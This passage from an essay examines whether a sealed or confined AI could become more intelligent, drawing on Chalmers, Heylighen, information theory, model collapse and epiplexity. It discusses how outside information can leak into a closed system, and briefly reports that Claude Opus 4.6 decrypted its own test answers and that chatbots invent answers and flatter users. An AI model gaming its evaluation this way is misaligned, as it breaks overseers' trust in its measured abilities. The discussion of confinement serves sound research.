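Heylighen worries that a sealed AI would lack values. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason for thinking so is that values need a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI in such an environment.

Designers can also supply values directly. Chalmers explains that a program that chooses according to decision theory has a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and whoever writes the rule determines what the program pursues. Designers can instead reward some kinds of behaviour during training. In chess, a single rule about who wins is enough to make millions of positions better or worse than others. But such a rule is useful only within its subject. The goal of winning at chess gives a program no reason to study prime numbers, and nobody has written an equally clear rule for becoming wiser.

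In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that designers can never provide the kind of goals that general intelligence requires. He notes that a living cell continuously makes its own parts, and that nobody assigned it its most basic goal, which is to go on existing. A program's goals, by contrast, always come from the people who wrote it and chose its data. Jaeger also distinguishes the "large world" of organisms, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, from the "small world" of a program, where everything is already well defined. He concludes that no purely algorithmic system will have general intelligence, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it artificially, they will do so in a biological laboratory.

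The origin of a goal does not seem to matter so much. Natural selection shaped the bacterium to want to survive, without any choice on its part, just as training shapes a program. Jaeger can reply that the bacterium's goal at least serves the bacterium, but people often solve difficult problems for employers whose aims they do not share, and this does not make them less intelligent.

Jaeger's claims about what programs can do have held up poorly. He writes that a purely syntactic system contains no double meanings, yet current language models routinely explain puns. He would call that mimicry, but if every success counts as mimicry, his argument no longer predicts what programs will be unable to do. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which is also the measure that matters for whether a sealed mind could become more capable.

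### Systems that work on themselves

Heylighen's argument about self-improvement relies on attractors, which are states or groups of states that a system moves towards and then stays in. If you enter 100 on a calculator and press the square-root key repeatedly, you get 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and then numbers closer and closer to 1. Starting with a million leads to the same place. Heylighen thinks that a program that repeatedly applies its intelligence to itself will behave in much the same way, finding the easy improvements in the first rounds and less and less in later ones.

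The square root converges because it is a contraction, a rule that brings any two numbers closer together by at least some fixed factor. For any number x above 1,

√x − 1 = (x − 1) / (√x + 1).

The denominator on the right is greater than 2, so each press more than halves the remaining distance to 1. Most rules are not contractions. If you keep doubling 100, you get 200, 400, 800 and so on without limit. If you keep squaring, the result depends on where you start: 0.9 shrinks to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 on its way to zero, while 1.1 grows to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1. Self-application alone therefore does not lead to stagnation. Squaring illustrates what Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff, in which designers below a certain level cannot produce better designers, although those above it could.

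A system can also converge on something excellent. To calculate the square root of 2, you can start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly average your guess with 2 divided by your guess. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, and after the fourth step the error is less than two trillionths. The guesses stop changing much because they are already very close to the answer. A self-improving program might likewise stop improving only when it had become extraordinarily good.

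Heylighen's second example is the supercompiler, a program invented by the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin to make other programs faster. It traces what a program would do with whole classes of inputs at once, then writes a new version without the redundant steps. You can also run the supercompiler on its own code to get a faster supercompiler, but repeating this does not lead to runaway improvement.

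A supercompiler has to preserve what a program does, so a supercompiled supercompiler gives the same output as the original for every input, only sooner. None of its descendants can find an improvement that the original would have missed. This is a good example of a system that gets faster without becoming more capable. But we can learn little from it about programs that may change what they do, such as Good's ultraintelligent machine, which is supposed to design machines that think of things it could not.

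Heylighen's third example is artificial life, in which researchers fill a computer with small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. The biologist Thomas Ray built one well-known system, Tierra, around 1990. He started it with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Soon there evolved parasites of 45 instructions that used their neighbours' copying code, and then hosts that could resist them. But simulations like this tend to produce a burst of novelty at the start and only minor changes afterwards.

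This is Heylighen's best evidence, because such systems can change what they do but still stop producing anything new. It is less clear that they stop because they are closed. The Earth is nearly closed too, and evolution here produced trees and whales. The obvious difference is that Tierra's organisms had little to adapt to except a block of memory and one another. Stagnation in such a small world supports the claim that intelligence needs rich surroundings, but it does not show that the richness has to come from outside.

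A sealed computer with fixed memory and no source of randomness must eventually repeat itself. With N bits of memory, it can be in 2^N different states. Each state determines the next, so once the computer returns to an earlier state, which it must do within 2^N steps, it repeats the same loop forever. This loop is called an attractor.

However, this may take a very long time. For N = 300, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. A computer that took a billion steps per second would need almost 5 × 10⁶³ times the present age of the universe, even though 300 bits store only about 37 characters of text. A real system could repeat itself much sooner, but even if each state's successor were picked at random, the first repetition would take about 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps on average. Finite memory is therefore no reason to expect a sealed program to run out of new states in practice, and if it stagnates, the cause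 will be the way it changes itself.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers uses the term "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether a series of designers behaves more like doubling or more like the square root depends on this assumption.

If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. Chalmers describes an alternative in which the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines will then never be more than about 21 per cent above their starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, so that the gain in generation n is 10/n per cent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), there is no upper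 limit, but it takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times the original level. One can therefore doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion without having to show that intelligence has a ceiling.

These percentages make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale, and the choice of scale matters. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth of 10 per cent becomes a series of equal steps, each a smaller percentage gain than the one before. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary idea of being much more intelligent.

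Chalmers also weakens the thesis so that it need only hold for one type of system, rather than every possible mind, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. He can even do without a general notion of intelligence. If better programmers are proportionately better at creating good programmers, programming ability could explode, and other abilities would rise with it to the extent that they depend on it. Chalmers accepts that some might depend on it very little, so machines might become extremely good programmers without becoming any better at making peace.

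Chalmers gives several reasons to believe some version of the thesis. It would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. Designers can also see a promising design some way off and go straight to it, so they aren't restricted to small improvements on what they already have. Small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

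The comparison with Turing helps Chalmers less than it seems to. Turing's idea of a computing machine came out of a problem posed by the mathematician David Hilbert, and he used methods Gödel had developed. He later worked with engineers and government money. Heylighen would say that much of the difference between Turing and the average person lay in the network around him. An equally gifted person without a mathematical tradition to draw on might, like the average person, have designed nothing important.

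A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks parodied Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, better than anyone at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the whole process. He adds that AI design may differ in both respects. The parody still weakens Good's argument, because it shows that the loop proves nothing without evidence, in the particular case, that each improvement produces a proportional improvement in the next generation. Chalmers agrees that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on this proportionality thesis, and says he was mildly disappointed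 that none of the commentators focused on it.

The thesis has to be even stronger for a designer confined to a closed environment. Engineers can build a device and see whether it works, but a confined designer can only run tests inside its environment, so its returns may diminish sooner. This need not happen if it is designing a better chess program, since the rules of chess are available inside. If it is designing a machine to cope with the outside world, the tests may mislead it.

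### The Global Brain and the forecasts of 2012

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to come from the Global Brain, which he defines as the intelligence that emerges from all people and machines as they interact through the internet. He compares it to a nervous system for society. People would contribute their values and their contact with the world, and computers would contribute their speed and memory. According to *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, groups can outdo even individual experts, sometimes with the help of technology such as online prediction markets.

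Heylighen's forecast about isolated programs has failed. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, says that domain-general AI already exists, because a single chatbot can combine material from many subjects and handle text, images and speech. She calls these systems savants because they have extreme abilities but also serious deficits, such as inventing answers and flattering users. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to its own test, and an expert system has no rules for anything like that. Yet these models have no evolutionary history, and they learned most of what they know from text, without the bodily contact with the world that Heylighen considered essential.

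The models do depend on people in the way he said such systems must. They learned from human writing, and developers adjusted them to human preferences. Opus 4.6 also needed software tools and a web that people had filled with answers. Its training text contains what people learned from a vast amount of bodily experience, such as how to carry a full cup of tea upstairs, as well as countless judgments about what matters.

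Heylighen could therefore say that language models rely on the experience of others. This would preserve his claim that intelligence draws on contact with the world, but not the claim that each intelligent system must have such contact itself. The difference is important for a mind in a closed environment, because its builders could give it the experience of others before sealing it. The success of language models is weaker evidence about a mind that starts without such experience.

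The evidence for the Global Brain is mixed. Schneider argues that people are becoming nodes in a global brain, sending information to it and receiving information from it. She thinks one will probably exist within five to ten years if current trends continue, and that it is hard to tell whether one exists already, because it could have hidden capacities. But she starts from individual AI systems that already surpass people in some respects and expects them to become connected, whereas Heylighen thought superhuman intelligence could arise only from the network as a whole. If Schneider is right about these systems, Heylighen was wrong on this point, although every one of them learned from text that the network had produced.

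## The argument that a closed system cannot gain information

Heylighen used examples to argue that a system that works only on itself will stagnate. Information theory seems to offer a proof in the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with something outside it. The theorem is sound, and critics of self-improving AI often cite it, but some have drawn conclusions from it that don't follow.

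### The theorem

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits that knowing Y tells you, on average, about X. Suppose X affects Z only through Y, so that once you know Y, Z gives you no further evidence about X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a sensor reports the result correctly nine times in ten. The report gives you about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If a clerk who is also right nine times in ten copies the report, the copy matches the coin 82 per cent of the time and gives you 0.32 bits. If a second, equally accurate clerk copies that copy, the figure falls to 0.20 bits. Perfect clerks would preserve the original 0.53 bits, but no clerk could add to them without other evidence about the coin.

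The proof computes in two ways how much Y and Z together tell you about X. You can learn Y first or Z first, and the total is the same:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y, and it is zero by assumption. The last term cannot be negative, because on average nobody loses information by learning something. So I(X;Z) cannot be greater than I(X;Y).

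### A model that writes its own training data

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* applies the theorem to self-training. Let X be some fact about the outside, and let Mₜ be the program's whole state after t rounds. In each round, the program uses Mₜ and some random numbers to write a text Dₜ. It then retrains on Dₜ, using more random numbers, and so reaches the state Mₜ₊₁. X can affect the new state only through the old one, so the theorem applies at both steps:

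I(X;Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Dₜ) ≤ I(X;Mₜ).

The program therefore never has more information about X than it had at the start. If someone tosses the coin after sealing the program in, the program will always have 0 bits about the result. If it read the sensor's report before being sealed in, it will have at most 0.53 bits, however long it runs.

Mutual information is an average over the ways the world might be, so the theorem doesn't rule out a lucky improvement in a particular case. Random noise in training might switch a program's answer from wrong to right. It might equally well switch it from right to wrong, and nothing inside the loop can be used to tell which has happened.

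The program can also become more accurate without gaining information. A sensor that is wrong nine times in ten because its wires are crossed gives you as much information about the coin as one that is right nine times in ten, provided you know to reverse its reports. A sealed program might treat the reports as correct for years, then work out from a wiring diagram in its memory that the wires were crossed. By reversing the reports, it would raise its accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent, although everything it needed had been in its memory from the beginning.

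### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that no outside data arrive during the loop. If a signal S arrives in round t, the limit becomes

I(X;Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Mₜ) + I(X;S|Mₜ).

The extra term is the information the signal gives about X beyond what the program already has. A yes-or-no answer adds at most 1 bit, and usually less. If the program correctly assigns "yes" a probability of 99 per cent, the answer adds 0.08 bits on average. A second copy of a book the program has memorised adds no information, even though a person wrote the book.

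The random numbers must also be independent of X. If the program gets them from a circuit whose electrical noise increases with temperature, they carry information about how warm the laboratory is, and over many months the program could learn something about the seasons. Designers who want a sealed system would have to treat its source of randomness as a possible channel for outside information.

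The theorem also assumes that Mₜ includes everything the program can consult. Many training systems keep the original human text, and a network rarely learns everything in it in one pass. If Mₜ stands only for the network's parameters, information about X can rise from round to round as the network trains on that text again. This does not violate the theorem, because the text was already inside the closed system. Similarly, a person in a simulation can keep learning about the outside as long as her surroundings contain traces of it that she hasn't noticed, such as signs of the designers' tastes. She is limited by the information in the whole closed environment, including her own mind.

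Finally, the proof assumes that no independent verifier judges the program's outputs. A random number generator contains no information about a lock's combination, but if you try its guesses on the lock, you gradually learn the combination because the lock rejects the wrong ones. With a thousand possible combinations, the first attempt gives you about 0.011 bits on average, and opening the lock brings the total to almost 10 bits. In machine learning, developers can similarly train a model only on outputs that pass a test, or use the test results to make successful kinds of output more likely.

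A verifier that changes along with the program may stop being independent. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a case from unfinished work, in which researchers trained a model to judge whether replies met users' requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to guess the requirements from the conversation and was repeatedly retrained on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer replies in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies never changed. The theorem implies only that the loop had no new information with which to correct the judge. A judge that became more lenient would have fitted the theorem just as well, so the paper overstates the case when it presents this result as what the theorem predicts.

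Freezing the judge prevents this drift but does not always raise the limit. If the judge is a frozen copy of the original program, everything in the loop still derives from M₀, so the program can at most recover information it has lost. A judge trained on different human data can give the program new information. But once designers seal that judge in with the program, the judge's information is part of what the combined system starts with, and that system cannot gain any more information about the outside.

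### The complexity of a program without input

A similar argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length. It applies to a single sealed program and needs no probabilities. Suppose a deterministic program receives no input and has reached the state sₙ after n steps. You can reconstruct sₙ if you know the starting state s₀ and the number n, because you can run the program again and stop it at the right moment. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so

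K(sₙ) ≤ K(s₀) + log₂ n + a small overhead.

The overhead includes a constant for the instruction to run the program and a few bits to mark where the step count ends. A computer running at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ steps, and log₂ of that is less than 90. Its state would therefore be more complex than at the start by at most the overhead plus about 90 bits, which is enough to store about eleven characters of text.

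The computer scientist Matt Mahoney applied this kind of reasoning to self-improving programs in a 2008 mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?* He asked for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside information and without a test that somebody else chose. In favour of such self-improvement, he listed evolution, which used only about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn 10⁹ bits. (Those brains learn from their senses, so the example is weak evidence about a sealed system.) Against it, he listed the claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself.

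Three months later Mahoney announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper with definitions. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) summarises the draft, which defines a goal as a rule that gives every output a score. A self-improving program can output a successor that does better at the same goal, which can do the same, and so on forever. The definition is easy to satisfy. If the goal is to print large numbers, version 1 can print the time it has had to run, version 2 twice that time, version 3 three times, and each version can write the next by adding one to its own version number.

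Mahoney proved that when a program repeatedly rewrites itself, the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n. You can reconstruct that version from only the first program and the number n, by running each program in turn to produce its successor. After a million generations, the program is at most about 20 bits more complex than the first, plus the overhead, however many steps each generation takes. Yampolskiy concludes that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

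Mahoney soon conceded, in messages quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), that his definition of self-improvement does not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output improves the longer it runs. He then tried to define self-improvement as improvement that uses no external information beyond what was available at the start, and said that machine learning, education and evolution would not count. Under this definition, the logarithmic limit applies to few of the systems that people now call self-improving.

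### Why complexity is a poor measure of improvement

In the same discussion, Peter de Blanc disproved the claim that no machine can output a more complex one. He imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are at most as complex as the original, so some descendant must be more complex. The parent of the first such descendant is no more complex than the original, so it has built a machine more complex than itself. The logarithmic term in the limit allows for this increase, which comes only from the longer model number.

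McCabe (2008), who quotes de Blanc's example, agrees with it but thinks complexity is irrelevant. A billion personal computers are not much more complex than one, because you can describe them as one computer repeated a billion times, but they can do far more work. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, an online discussion of a more recent version of the argument, argues that a program could in principle simulate any successor it could build, but that the successor might run much faster than the simulation. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time.

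The limit also applies to the state of the whole closed system, and a part can be more complex than the whole. A program of a few hundred bits can print every possible string of 1,000 zeros and ones. The complete list therefore has a complexity of at most a few hundred bits, but most of the strings on it have a complexity close to 1,000 bits, because it takes about that many bits to specify one of them. In the same way, a mind inside a simple, deterministic world could become more complex than its world, but this would not give it information about anything beyond that world.

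Yampolskiy offers a different proof that a program cannot intentionally increase its own abilities. If a program modifies itself and then solves a problem it supposedly could not solve, the modification was one of the steps by which the original program reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. This proof works only by counting any ability a program could acquire as one it already has, which is like saying that a newborn can do long division because it could later learn how.

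Randomness makes the gap between complexity and knowledge much larger. If a program tosses a coin a million times and stores the results, its state will almost certainly become about a million bits more complex, because the results probably have no shorter description. A deterministic program could not add that much complexity in any realistic time. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Complexity and Intelligence* that random, purposeless changes are the quickest way to raise Kolmogorov complexity. But the million bits contain no information about who built the program's computer, or about anything else outside the system.

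Random bits can still match an outside fact by accident. Twenty coin tosses have about a one-in-a-million chance of reproducing a hidden 20-bit code. Even if they did, the program would contain no evidence favoring that sequence over the million or so others it could have produced.

### Copying and loss

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, claimed to prove that a generative model must degenerate as a growing share of its training data comes from its own output. Zenil wrote the revised version with two colleagues. It contains the example of the drawers and makes a narrower case.

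The argument begins with the observation that training on a program's own output rewards imitation. Suppose a program assigns a 70 per cent probability to a coin landing heads, when the true figure is 50. It generates long lists of imaginary tosses, 70 per cent of them heads, and a successor is trained to predict them. The average penalty is 0.88 bits per toss if the successor also predicts 70 per cent heads, and 1 bit if it predicts the correct 50 per cent. In general, the penalty is smallest when the successor exactly reproduces its predecessor's probabilities, so the best possible result of this training is a perfect copy. Any improvement must come from something other than imitation.

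In practice, even the copying is imperfect, because the successor learns from a finite sample. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation takes its probabilities directly from N outputs of the previous one, diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per round. A program that initially gives two answers equally often has a diversity of 0.5. With 100 outputs per round, average diversity falls to 0.18 after 100 rounds, and eventually only one answer remains, selected by chance regardless of whether it is true. Networks trained in other ways may behave differently, and experiments on model collapse have measured how much accuracy and diversity such networks lose.

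The first version of the paper said that diversity, measured as entropy, falls in each round by at least a positive amount that depends only on the sample size. The revised version calls such a universal decrease too strong a claim. A program that always or almost always gives the same answer has little or no diversity left to lose.

The first version also treated degeneration as inevitable once the share of outside data approaches zero, which the revision shows to be wrong. Zenil had also written that searching through small programs for explanations of the data escapes the data-processing inequality. The revision withdraws this claim, since the inequality applies to this method like any other. The search may find a pattern that an ordinary network misses, but only if the pattern is already in the data.

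### How much outside data is enough

The correction about outside data rests on the same mixture model that showed earlier how a loop can stay open as its outside share shrinks. If a share αₛ of the training data in round s comes from outside and the program learns the mixture perfectly, its error is multiplied by (1 − αₛ). After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is the product

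(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₜ).

If outside data always make up 1 per cent of the mixture, the fraction of the program's original error remaining after 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, even though the program has written 99 per cent of its training data itself.

Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on remove the error in the end because the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/(t + 1), and this approaches zero as t grows.

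Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast. Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². When you multiply the factors from k = 2 to k = m, most terms cancel, leaving (m + 1)/(2m). This falls from 3/4 after the first round towards 1/2, but never reaches it.

The error disappears if the shares of outside data in successive training rounds add up to a sum that grows without limit, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. If the sum is finite, some error remains, provided every share is below 100 per cent. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, for example, never exceeds 0.65, so the outside data from all the rounds together would amount to less than two-thirds of one round's training data.

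Real training also adds sampling noise, so the program needs enough examples for the outside data to outweigh it. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still vanishes on average if successive rounds contain 4, 9, 16, ... examples, of which 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... come from outside. The number of outside examples per round then grows (2, 3, 4, ...) even as their share shrinks. A developer who reports only that most of a model's training data are synthetic therefore leaves out the important figure, which is the amount of outside data.

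### Autonomy and closure

Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from epistemic closure. A program is autonomous if it works without people, and epistemically closed if nothing independent of its current beliefs can correct it. A program that rewrites its own code and times each version is autonomous but not epistemically closed, and the same is true of a self-taught chess program.

A small experiment compared closed and open loops. A computer chose hidden rules from a list of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. The learning programs saw the first 8 bits of a sequence and then had 14 rounds to add evidence. In the closed loop, the program added bits that its current best rule predicted. In one open loop, it received the true value of a randomly chosen bit each round. In the other, it asked for the bit on which the remaining rules disagreed most.

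Across 48 hidden rules, the closed loop ended with 53.8 per cent accuracy on later bits, hardly better than guessing, and found the right rule only once. The loop that received random true bits reached 99 per cent accuracy and found 42 of the rules. The loop that chose its questions found all 48, after about five rounds on average. All three remained perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency could not show whether a program was learning.

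The open loops could hardly have failed, since the correct rule was on the list and the answers were always true. Still, the experiment illustrates how little outside information may be needed. Fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item in a list of 11,250. The third loop started with 8 bits and usually needed about 5 more.

A loop is harder to keep open when the program has to improve its own judge. The rules of chess stay the same while a chess program gets better, but a machine that is supposed to become more intelligent in general would have to revise its tests, set itself new goals and decide what to measure. The more of this it does itself, the wider the gap that Zenil and colleagues found in Good's argument. The gap doesn't follow from the data-processing inequality, which doesn't cover how good a judge a program can build from the information it has.

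### Contingent facts, mathematics and skill

The inequality limits what a sealed mind can know about contingent facts, those that could have been otherwise, such as the result of a coin toss or the number of people in the laboratory. The trillionth binary digit of π is not contingent, because it is the same in every possible world. In ordinary probability theory it has no uncertainty, so its mutual information with anything is zero before and after a program calculates it. The inequality therefore places no limit on how much mathematics a closed system can discover.

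A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so anyone who has the number has, in this technical sense, all the information about the factors, even if finding them would take longer than a human lifetime. Zenil and colleagues use factoring, as they used the drawers, to distinguish having information from having extracted it. The first version of the paper concluded, without making this distinction, that a closed loop allows no growth in intelligence because it generates no new knowledge.

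A program can learn a great deal from a verifier even when the verifier adds no information about the outside world. For example, a proof checker's verdict follows from the proof and the axioms, so it doesn't increase the mutual information between the outside world and a program that already has both. To count what the program learns as a gain in information, we have to treat mathematical truths as uncertain, as they are for a reasoner who hasn't worked them out. Measures such as usable information and epiplexity try to do this by counting only what an observer with limited computing power can extract.

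A closed system can also become faster or more skilful without learning anything about the outside. A chess program that trains against itself may become unbeatable but learn nothing about the weather outside its laboratory. If it were sealed in with weather records, it might learn to forecast better, but only as far as the information in those records allows.

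## What reasoning can add without new data, and where logic stops it

Suppose a mind in a closed environment faces a locked safe. The safe opens with a 20-bit number that someone outside chose by tossing a coin twenty times. There are 1,048,576 possible numbers, and nothing inside the environment depends on which one came up. If the mind gets one guess, its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, however clever it is.

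The prime safe opens with a prime factor of 8,051, a number on the wall. The mind could try the primes in order and would find a factor at the 23rd, 83. Or it might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, which is 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Either way, it can multiply the factors to check its answer before touching the safe.

A clever method helps more as the number on the wall gets longer. If the number has 40 digits and is the product of two 20-digit primes, a computer that tries a billion primes a second could need about 70 years to factor it. With a good factoring method, an ordinary laptop needs less than a minute. The data-processing inequality rules out any such method for the random safe, but not for the prime safe, where the number on the wall already determines the answer.

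### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers have long been puzzled that anyone can learn something from a problem like the prime safe. On a standard account, a statement's information consists of the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out nothing that the premises don't already rule out. Every valid argument should then be uninformative, and so should all of mathematics. In the 1970s the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

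Hintikka's answer was to distinguish two measures of information. Depth information counts only the possibilities that are consistent, and deduction never increases it. Surface information also counts possibilities that only look consistent so far, and deduction can increase it by exposing a contradiction in one of them. For example, you can think it possible that 71 divides 8,051 until you do the division, which shows that it was never possible.

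However, Hintikka's two measures coincide for arguments that use only words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that these arguments can be informative too, because they can be extremely hard to check. With 100 basic statements, each true or false, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Checking them all at a billion per second would take a computer some 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist for many cases, but no known method is fast for all of them.

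D'Agostino and Floridi proposed measuring an argument's difficulty by the temporary assumptions it needs. Suppose you know that Ann or Bob locked the safe and that Ann did not. You can conclude that Bob did without assuming anything else. Now suppose you know only that one of them locked it and that each of them always leaves the key in the drawer. To conclude that the key is in the drawer, you have to assume first that Ann locked the safe, then that Bob did, and see that the key ends up there in both cases. The more deeply an argument nests such assumptions, the more work it takes and the more a real reasoner learns from it.

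The difference between ideal and real reasoners resolves most of the puzzle about a sealed mind. An ideal reasoner would already know every consequence of its beliefs and gain nothing from thinking, but a real one has limited time and can gain a great deal.

### What a learner with limited time can extract

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to learning from data. They want to measure how much structure a learner can find in a fixed amount of computing time.

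Take every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that time. For each program P, add its own length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to record the data X with the help of its predictions. The best program, P\*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E means the average. The length of P\* is the data's epiplexity, which measures learnable structure. The second term, calculated for P\*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this learner.

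Suppose the data consist of 1,000 bits. A 20-bit program treats them all as coin tosses, so it needs 1,000 more bits to record them, or 1,020 in total. A 220-bit program uses patterns in the data to cut those 1,000 bits to 500, for a total of 720. If these are the only candidates, the epiplexity is 220 bits. But if the longer program is too slow for the time limit, the learner must use the shorter one, and the epiplexity of the same data is 20 bits.

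A deterministic calculation can create what looks like new information to a mind with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, a mind with unlimited time faces only 256 bits of uncertainty, because it could try every seed, while one with limited time faces nearly a million. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The string's epiplexity stays close to zero, so the calculation has produced a lot of apparent randomness but almost nothing to learn.

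Other calculations produce structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata made of a single row of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. After 48 steps the reversals have cancelled out and the row has merely shifted along. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
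- Under rule 30, the result looked random to the models. They made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and there was almost no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54, patterns form that move and collide. The models kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

All three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computing to run. A sealed mind that generates its own data therefore has to choose its calculations well, because most of its effort could produce noise.

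A learner may even need abilities that the process generating its data lacks. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a murder mystery that names the criminal on the last page. To predict the name, a reader has to solve the crime, but the writer could have picked a murderer and invented clues to fit. Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this by running rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hiding some of the starting cells from the model. The model eventually learned to make the best possible predictions, apparently by testing every combination of hidden cells against the parts of the answer it had already seen. The computing needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, since 10 allow about a thousand combinations and 20 allow about a million.

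The order of the data matters as well. If you read two large primes and then their product, you can predict the product by multiplying. If you read the product first, you have to factor it to predict the primes. In Shannon's theory both orders carry the same total information, but a limited learner finds the second far harder. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order with records of chess games. Some models read the moves and then the final position, while others read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. With enough computing, the harder order gave higher epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a limited learner can extract from data. After further training, the models that had learned from the harder order were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

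Epiplexity can also fall when a learner gets more computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, direct prediction did better, and epiplexity rose as the models learned more about the moving patterns. Beyond a certain amount, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the short rule and had enough computing power to run it. Some of what a limited mind learns therefore substitutes for calculations it cannot carry out.

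Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how neural networks improve during training. Their simpler estimate is usually several times higher than their stricter one, although the two tend to rank data similarly. The team has proved only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow growth. They also point out that a model may acquire a great deal of structure that is useless for a given task. For example, studying rule 54 would not help a sealed mind find the number that opens the random safe.

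Still, designers could use such a measure to choose which data to give a mind before closing it off. In one comparison, web text had more epiplexity than the same amount of chess data, and small photographs had the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

### Schaul's three conditions

Epiplexity measures how much a learner takes in, whether or not any of it is worthwhile. Schaul asks what would keep a closed system improving at something in particular. He uses the term Socratic learning for cases where an agent's language output becomes its later input, as in a conversation that never draws on new observations. His three conditions for success are feedback, coverage and scale.

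The agent needs feedback that identifies which changes the outside observer would consider improvements, even though the observer cannot send any scores into the closed system. Without this feedback, the agent still changes, but nothing guides those changes toward improvement. The feedback must also be frequent and detailed enough to be useful.

Coverage means that the agent keeps producing varied enough experience. A perfect judge of essays will not help an agent that only writes limericks, because the judge can rank what the agent produces but cannot make it write anything else.

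Scale means enough memory and computing power, and Schaul sets this condition aside for most of his argument.

Schaul's example of an agent that proves the Riemann hypothesis shows how the conditions work together. The observer cares only whether the agent has found that proof. The agent cannot see this goal and instead earns a point whenever a proof checker accepts a new proof of any statement in a collection. It can also write new statements and store them as lemmas, which helps it explore. Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a checker can reliably tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

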